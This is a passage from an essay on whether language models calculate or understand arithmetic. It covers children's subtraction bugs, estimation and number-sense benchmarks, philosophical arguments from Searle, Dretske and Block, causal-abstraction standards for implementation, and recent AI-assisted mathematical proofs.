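| Hundreds | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Answer | 24 | 124 |

The same child will answer 45 for 561 − 526, instead of 35. With random digits, about a third of three-digit subtractions need no borrowing, and the child gets all of those right. Only one step of the child's method is wrong, but a score of 33% would suggest that the child barely knows how to subtract. Kurt VanLehn, who extended this research in the 1980s, argued that many bugs arise when children get stuck at a step they haven't mastered and improvise a way past it.

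Some of the rules researchers suspect models use, such as looking only one column to the right for a carry, resemble these bugs. But leading models' missed carries are less regular than a child's bug, because the models get most close carries right and miss others without an obvious pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer was usually odd or even to match the correct digit, a pattern that doesn't fit any skipped step in long multiplication.

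People do use odd and even numbers to reject some wrong answers without working out the sum. To prevent this, the researchers who ran the 1999 brain scans made nearly all their wrong answers odd when the right answer was odd, and even when it was even.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models can work out a pupil's wrong rule from one mistake and predict the pupil's answer to a differently worded problem. Nine models solved 66% of problems correctly but predicted only 40% of the pupils' answers. Stating the wrong rule in the prompt didn't help, as three of the larger models predicted 47.5% of the answers when told the rule and 49.3% when they had to infer it from an example. Forgetting to reduce a column is no harder than reducing it, so difficulty with the steps doesn't easily explain this result. The result looks more like the trouble Qwen3 32B had when Barman and colleagues gave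 it a procedure other than its own.

### When a rough answer is enough

People often estimate instead of calculating exactly. To leave a 20% tip on a $61 bill, many would take 20% of $60 and leave $12. *StreetMath* (Tseng, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 questions about shopping, discounts, taxes, unit prices and tips to test whether models also estimate. Each question offered the exact answer, an estimate within 20% of it, and two answers far off. The prompt encouraged estimating and discouraged exact calculation.

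All five models, with between three and seven billion parameters, chose the exact answer more often than the good estimate. Dream-v0-Instruct-7B chose the exact answer all 1,000 times, and Mamba-GPT-3B chose it 459 times and the estimate 174 times. The paper gives conflicting totals for the other three models, such as 514 and 806 exact answers for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

These results don't fit the idea that language models can only approximate, since the models often gave exact answers when the prompt asked for rough ones. They are weak evidence about harder sums, because shopping problems use small numbers. Tseng and colleagues conclude that models lack people's habit of saving mental effort. That seems right, but lacking this habit isn't clearly a fault in arithmetic. People round because exact mental calculation is tiring, and a model that can easily get the exact answer has less need to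 round.

They also removed some of each model's parameters, aiming to keep or discard those important for exact arithmetic. Removing even a small share reduced scores on school word problems to nearly zero, while most models' *StreetMath* scores held steady or improved. This resembles the separation between exact and approximate arithmetic in people, but the tests also differ in format. A damaged model can still pick the most plausible of four widely spaced answers on *StreetMath*, whereas a school problem requires it to produce one exact number.

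Shortcuts can also lead to exact answers. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of 98 × 14, which a person can work out as 1,400 − 28 by noticing that 98 is close to 100. They tested five models on problems with and without such shortcuts. On four-digit problems with a shortcut, the models used it in 20% to 39% of their answers when asked to reason step by step, and in 68% to 86% when the prompt encouraged number sense. With eight-digit numbers, the number-sense prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

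The models were much worse at judging whether a problem had a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini classified every problem as having one, and the best of the five models correctly identified only 21% of the problems labeled as having none. The benchmark may be partly at fault, since it lists 47 × 40 as a problem without a shortcut, although most people would multiply 47 by 4 and add a zero. Zhuang and colleagues also compare the models with an account of number sense from mathematics education, rather than with people who took the same test, so the size of any gap between models and people is unknown.

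### Does human error excuse the models?

An adult can understand addition and still recall 7 + 8 from memory, work out 4 + 7 by going through 10, and sometimes make mistakes. If these are compatible with understanding in a person, then a lookup table, a bag of heuristics or a missed carry doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

The fact that people also use shortcuts is a fairly weak reply to doubts about whether a model calculates, because many of people's shortcuts are exact. Turning 4 + 7 into 7 + 3 + 1 can't change the total, so a person who does this is still calculating. A rule that ignores carries from two columns away can give the wrong total. People also usually know when they are estimating. Someone who leaves a $12 tip on a $61 bill doesn't believe that $12 is exactly 20%, whereas a model that makes a carrying error can output 704 as the exact sum of 478 and 326.

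An adult who can't add two 20-digit numbers mentally can add them on paper with the column method, which extends to numbers of any length. The leading models of late 2026 can do much the same by writing out their steps, so people and models now differ much less on this point. A fair comparison would let both write out their work, or neither.

Noticing a slip is a second ability. An adult who gets 124 for 408 − 384 can see that the two numbers are less than 100 apart, so the answer must be wrong. The approximate number sense gives exact arithmetic a check that doesn't depend on the procedure. The child with the borrowing bug either doesn't make this check or doesn't trust it. Models can also compare an answer with an estimate, but there is less evidence that they reliably do so unless asked.

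An adult may also be able to explain why the method works. In 408 − 384, the extra ten in the tens column is one of the four hundreds, so only three hundreds remain. Someone who knows this can correct the child's rule instead of only marking the answer wrong. But many adults subtract correctly without being able to explain borrowing, and a model can produce a correct explanation of carrying while adding in some other way.

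## What would it take for a model to understand arithmetic?

An adult who borrows correctly when subtracting but doesn't know why it works has what the psychologist Richard Skemp called instrumental understanding. *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (1976), his essay for mathematics teachers, defines this as having a rule and being able to use it, and relational understanding as knowing both what to do and why. Skemp compared instrumental understanding to knowing a few fixed routes through a town, and relational understanding to having a map. Fixed routes are quick to learn, but someone who knows only those routes is lost after one wrong turn.

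The reason carrying works fits on one line. Suppose a column counts multiples of 10ᵏ, and its digits and any incoming carry add up to t. Write t as 10c + d, where d is a single digit. Then

t × 10ᵏ = c × 10ᵏ⁺¹ + d × 10ᵏ

so writing d and carrying c leaves the total unchanged. Someone who sees this also knows when to carry at a number other than ten. To add 3 hours 47 minutes and 2 hours 38 minutes, they turn 85 minutes into 1 hour 25 minutes and get 6 hours 25 minutes. Someone who has only the rule may write 347 above 238 and get 585.

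A teacher can often find out whether a pupil has relational understanding by asking why a method works. This works badly with language models, because their training text is full of explanations of carrying, and Claude 3.5 Haiku recited one that didn't describe how it had added. Changing the problem is a better test. The reasoning model that added 66 and 50 in base 7 carried at seven, as the reason for carrying requires. GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but was bad at adding in it.

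### Do numerals mean anything to a machine?

Skemp took it for granted that pupils know what numbers are. Some philosophers deny that machines know even this. John Searle spent decades attacking the idea, described in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002), that the mind is a program and the brain is the hardware. The best-known attack is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by matching and copying shapes as the rules direct, Searle passes out answers that read like a native speaker's without understanding a word of them. Since a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The 1980 paper also says that adding machines understand nothing.

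The letter code that Yan and colleagues invented works well as an arithmetic version of Searle's Chinese Room. Someone with the table of single-letter sums and the rules for adding in columns could answer "hyr + ive" with "rih" without suspecting that the letters were digits. That person would still be calculating in the classical sense, which requires no insight. If Searle is right, calculating isn't the same as understanding, but his argument gives no reason to doubt that a model calculates.

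Searle's critics usually reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do everything in their head, and still understand no Chinese. Arithmetic allows a better reply, because Chinese words stand for things outside the room, such as rice and rain, while arguably all there is to being the number six is its place among the other numbers. The person with the letter code could notice that adding u never changes anything, and that adding d always moves to the next letter in a fixed order. After working out the whole pattern, they would know that the letters were numerals. It is hard to name a fact of pure arithmetic that they would still lack, though they might not know how to use the numerals to count apples.

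This reply supports the claim that a language model understands arithmetic only if the model represents those relations and can use them in new ways. It doesn't support the same claim about a pocket calculator, which has the column rules but can't do anything else with them. Searle's argument applies to any program, so it doesn't distinguish between the two, and no test result or discovery about a model's internals could count against it.

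In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Fred Dretske argued that machines manipulate numerals without adding numbers, since the numerals have meaning only for the people who use the machines. According to Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Dretske thinks machines lack a causal connection between signs and the things they stand for. The sight of a dog can make a person say "dog", but dogs have no such effect on a line of code about dogs. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, adds that symbols carry information only if they have some relevance for whoever manipulates them.

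The philosopher Larry Hauser answered that a pocket calculator thinks, because calculating is thinking and a pocket calculator calculates. He points out that people blind from birth can talk meaningfully about red. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske because nobody can see or touch them. Perhaps "2" means two only to someone who can apply it to pairs of things, but a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, or the carries in a mental sum. Hauser suggests that a calculator could similarly count key presses.

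William Rapaport, a computer scientist, replied that an ordinary calculator can't count its key presses, although its buttons do connect numerals with states inside it. He agrees that a calculator thinks in the weak sense of doing one thing that counts as thinking, but argues that it lacks the "full theory of arithmetic" needed to think in a stronger sense. It doesn't know what adding is, can't relate sums to counting, and can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers.

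Language models can do much of what Rapaport's calculator can't. They can turn word problems into formulas, write new problems, and explain what an answer means. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons to add 6 and 8 as to find the month six months after August, so what those neurons represent isn't tied to one kind of symbol. A model that accepts images can also say how many apples are in a photograph, which gives its numerals a limited version of the connection Dretske wanted. The objection is therefore much stronger against calculators than against models.

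It is harder to say whether a sum has any relevance for a model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, endorse an argument that training gives a network's internal states a function of their own. Training might keep a state because it helps to produce correct outputs when a number ends in 9. If that state then becomes active for a number that ends in 6, the network has made a mistake by its own standard, not only by ours. A calculator's states, by contrast, get their function from its designers. But a wrong total doesn't harm a model as a wrong bill harms a shopper, so this argument won't satisfy anyone who thinks that understanding requires having something at stake.

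### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. The machine finds a listed conversation that starts like the current one and types the next line from it. It would pass for a person for an hour, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence belongs to the programmers who thought up the replies.

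The printed table of sums is the arithmetic version of Block's machine. Block estimated that the list of conversations might contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe, but replied that the machine only needs to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. For actual models, size matters. A table of all sums of two numbers with up to 20 digits would have 10⁴⁰ entries, and one for numbers with up to 1,000 digits would have 10²⁰⁰⁰. GPT-6.1 Sol adds most random 1,000-digit numbers correctly, so it can't be looking up the finished answers. It also isn't echoing anyone, as the chess player does, because its training text would not have contained those sums.

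A smaller table can be part of a sound method. A table of 200 entries covers every pair of digits, with and without an incoming carry, and a clerk who uses it column by column can add numbers of any length. Block's argument counts against looking up whole answers but not single steps, since people who can add also rely on memorised sums such as 8 + 6.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that Block's lookup table is as unintelligent as it seems. If scientists wrote a program that models a human mind, other software could automatically convert it into an enormous table, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table is too.

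This is less convincing for arithmetic. Anyone can make a table of sums by running an adding program on the million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. But looking up 478 + 356 in the table isn't adding, because the program did the adding when it made the table. The program could also add numbers above 999, which the table doesn't cover. This difference doesn't show in Block's example because of the one-hour limit.

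Block admits that people could in some sense keep talking sensibly forever if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or died, whereas the machine would run out of entries. But this claim depends on distinguishing how a person produces replies from what interferes with that process, and a theory based only on behaviour can't do that. People make the same distinction when they say that a clerk could add any two numbers with enough paper and time. A pocket calculator passes Block's test because it works out each answer, so unless calculators understand addition, passing the test can't be enough for understanding either.

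### Abilities and internal organisation

Many philosophers describe understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, and ability-based accounts focus on what this grasp allows someone to do. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Alison Hills and Henk de Regt that links understanding to the ability to handle new circumstances and judge what would follow if things were different. Someone who understands that 478 + 356 = 834 can say without adding again that 479 + 356 = 835 and 834 − 356 = 478. They can also find the missing digit in 4_8 + 356 = 834, and would carry at nine instead of ten if they were adding in base nine.

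Such abilities are easy to test, and the tests are the same for people and machines. Current models can do all these things for numbers of ordinary size. But a large enough table could also contain the answers, so Block's objection applies again. Some philosophers therefore require both the abilities and a certain kind of process behind them.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, each based on a kind of structure that researchers have found inside networks. Conceptual understanding requires an internal state that stands for the same thing however it appears in the text. In arithmetic, this could be a state shared by "5" and "five". State-of-the-world understanding links such states into facts. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact mechanism that produces them all. State-of-the-world understanding fits arithmetic awkwardly, because Beckmann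 and Queloz define it by facts that could have been otherwise, and 7 + 8 must equal 15. The nearest equivalent is a set of memorised sums.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is the network in which Nanda and colleagues found addition by rotation. This mechanism allowed the network to discard the sums it had memorised. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the mechanism meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it produces every entry in the addition table from one principle, relies on geometric relations that really hold, and gives correct answers to new problems.

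A pocket calculator's adding circuit also meets most of these conditions. It is compact, it is based on true mathematics, and it handles sums nobody has tried before. The network learned its principle, whereas engineers built in the calculator's, but how a system acquired a mechanism seems a poor basis for deciding whether it understands. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that their three kinds of understanding build on each other, and that a calculator lacks concepts. But this reply would count against their own example, because the small network can do nothing with numbers except add them on one circle.

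Like the adult who borrows correctly but can't say why, the network uses the identity for cos(a + b) without representing why the identity is true or why it gives the right sum. What Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding is therefore close to a very reliable form of Skemp's instrumental understanding.

Their account is more useful for comparing mechanisms than for deciding whether a system understands. They recommend asking which kind of mechanism handles a given task, rather than whether language models in general understand. A single model may use a general mechanism for one sum and memorised facts or a heuristic for another. They also distinguish understanding that becomes fixed during training from the ability to work out a new principle when a problem requires it. The small network has only the fixed kind of understanding. A language model shows some of the ability to work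 out new principles when it uses the instructions in its prompt to work out how to carry in an unfamiliar base.

### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

To say that a network contains a mechanism for addition, one needs a standard for when a physical system carries out an algorithm. Egan's *How to think about mental content* gives a simple one, on which a system computes addition if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that the states for two numbers cause the state for their sum. But with enough effort, one can find a mapping for almost anything. Searle remarked that by a loose standard, the moving molecules in a wall are running a word processor.

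Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require the mapping to remain correct when someone interferes with the system. They describe both the network, L, and the algorithm, H, as sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. A function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω translates interventions in the same way. The algorithm is a correct description of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

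τ(result of running L after i) = result of running H after ω(i)

In other words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the translated change in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that compares pairs of objects, but the test also works for long addition. For 36 + 59, the units add up to 15, the carry is 1, and the answer is 95. Changing the carry to 0 makes the answer 85. A network that carries out long addition should therefore have some part that represents the carry. If a researcher runs the network on 36 + 59 but replaces that part's value with its value from 36 + 52, where nothing carries, the network should answer 85.

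Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably fail this test, because Anthropic's researchers found no separate carry when it added these numbers. It might pass a test for an algorithm that uses one variable for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. The standard can therefore distinguish between two methods that give the same totals.

This standard still has a problem with loose mappings. For 36 + 59, a device could look up the answer, 95, in one printed table and the carry, 1, in another, without ever adding the tens digits, 3 and 5. But a mapping can define "the tens before the carry" as the tens digit of the answer minus the carry, 9 − 1 = 8, as if the device had worked out 3 + 5. To change this value to 6, a researcher would have to replace the whole answer table with one that gives 75. If the standard allows such interventions, the device counts as carrying out long addition.

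Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, and also a theorem that Sutter and colleagues published in 2025. Under this theorem, if mappings can be arbitrarily complicated, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, given mild conditions on the network's size and structure. The researchers still found such mappings very hard to construct in practice.

One solution is to allow only simple mappings. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained to compare pairs of objects, rotating the activations was enough to reveal the expected algorithm. But they argue that even a contrived mapping describes a genuine implementation, though it is a poor explanation. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do in cases that researchers didn't use to find the mapping. If they locate the carry using sums below 50, changing it should have the predicted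 effect on larger sums too. The device with two tables would give no such predictions for numbers outside its tables. The swaps between sums and months in Llama 3.1 8B are good evidence by this standard, because they worked across two different kinds of question.

It is also hard to say which algorithm a network implements if it sometimes adds wrongly. Strictly, the algorithm includes the errors, so the network computes something like Kripke's quus, a function that matches addition only for some numbers. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the correct algorithm may still explain the network better, for example if the larger system treats its wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them.

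This account gives a reasonable standard for calculation, as long as the mapping is simple and keeps working in new cases. It doesn't settle whether a system understands arithmetic, because a pocket calculator meets the standard.

### Theorems and long sums

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Yet in Mohsenvand's test, from October 2026, Claude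 Opus 5.5 got three of 20 sums of 1,000-digit numbers wrong, although a patient schoolchild could attempt such sums on paper.

Mathematicians had already noticed that models' abilities are uneven. Vatter, a mathematics professor, describes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* how models solve problems people need years of study to approach, yet "frequently stumble on basic logic". Vatter sees nothing like this in students. In August 2026, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to identify the models' strengths in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major problems, which Gowers called extraordinarily impressive. But Gowers noted that, of the most famous problems models had solved, almost all were solved by finding counterexamples. As The Next Web explains in *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples,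 not proofs*, a counterexample is a single object for which a general claim fails, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

That difference resembles the one between getting many sums right and having a method that is right for all of them, but it isn't always sharp. Gowers gives the example of Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, Vinogradov found one number beyond which this always holds, and so refuted the claim that no such number exists. Yet everyone would call the result a theorem, not a counterexample. Gowers also stressed that models can find difficult proofs, and expected the post to go out of date quickly. It did three months later, when Alpöge and Claude completed a proof that covers infinitely many cases.

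Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI's mathematical results were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. That was in August, when Anthropic had published only an attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis. Applying a known technique where no expert had thought to use it still requires seeing that it fits, which is a large part of what people mean by understanding mathematics.

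Models make more mistakes in long sums than in Lean proofs partly because Lean checks their work. It rejects any step that doesn't follow from the previous ones, so a mistake can't survive in the finished proof. A model working out a 1,000-digit sum without tools gets no such check. If it could check each column with a program, it would presumably make very few mistakes in sums too.

People can also understand mathematics and still make simple mistakes. According to a well-known story, Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, offered 57 as an example of a prime number, although it is 3 × 19. Nobody concludes from this that he didn't understand primes. Understanding a theory is a different skill from carrying out a long routine without mistakes, which a pocket calculator can do without understanding the theory.

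The leading models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits, so they are not examples of understanding entirely without calculation. The Riemann proof does not by itself show what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proofs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for *Differentiable Exact Learning* are more direct evidence about addition. They establish that certain simple procedures correctly add numbers of any length, which requires stating exactly why a rule for carrying works in every case. Few people who add correctly every day could write such a proof. But a model that can prove a method correct may still use a different one when it adds.

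### The criteria side by side

These accounts use five criteria for understanding arithmetic. A system is reliable if it gives right answers, and general if it also gives them for cases beyond those it has learned. It meets the mechanism criterion if it has a sound internal procedure, and the explanation criterion if it can say how and why that procedure works. The fifth criterion is a grasp of the reasons, which means that they also guide what the system does, for instance when it adapts a rule or notices a mistake.

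| Criterion | Printed table up to 999 | Pocket calculator | Adult who adds by rote | Leading models that write out steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Always right | Always right | Usually right | No errors up to 100 digits in one test, some at 1,000 |
| Generality | None | Up to the size of its display | Any length, with paper | Very long numbers, but the training data are secret |
| Mechanism | Looks up answers | Sound procedure | Sound procedure | Visible steps, but unknown internals |
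| Explanation | None | None | How, but not why | How and why |
| Grasp of reasons | None | None | Little | Some signs, but few direct tests |

Reliability is a poor guide to understanding, since a printed table is more reliable than an adult. Generality and a sound mechanism are better criteria for calculation because they exclude the table but include the calculator. Anyone who thinks calculators don't understand arithmetic has to require that a system explain its answers or grasp the reasons for them, or else agree with Searle or Dretske that understanding takes something other than performance and mechanism.

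Explaining arithmetic is too easy a test of understanding for a model that has read thousands of textbooks. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* cites a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts every statement of a rule of inference but never draws the conclusion. The essay compares this to correcting a reasoning model that agrees with each correction and then makes the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in the models they tested, which were no better at applying a pupil's wrong rule when the prompt stated it.

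Causal interventions could directly test whether a model's explanation of its arithmetic affects how it calculates. Suppose researchers found the internal state that represents the base a model is working in and changed it from ten to nine. If the model then explained that columns carry at nine but kept carrying at ten, its explanation would have no influence on how it adds. If the explanation and the carrying changed together, that would be much better evidence that the model adds as it does because it knows what a carry is.
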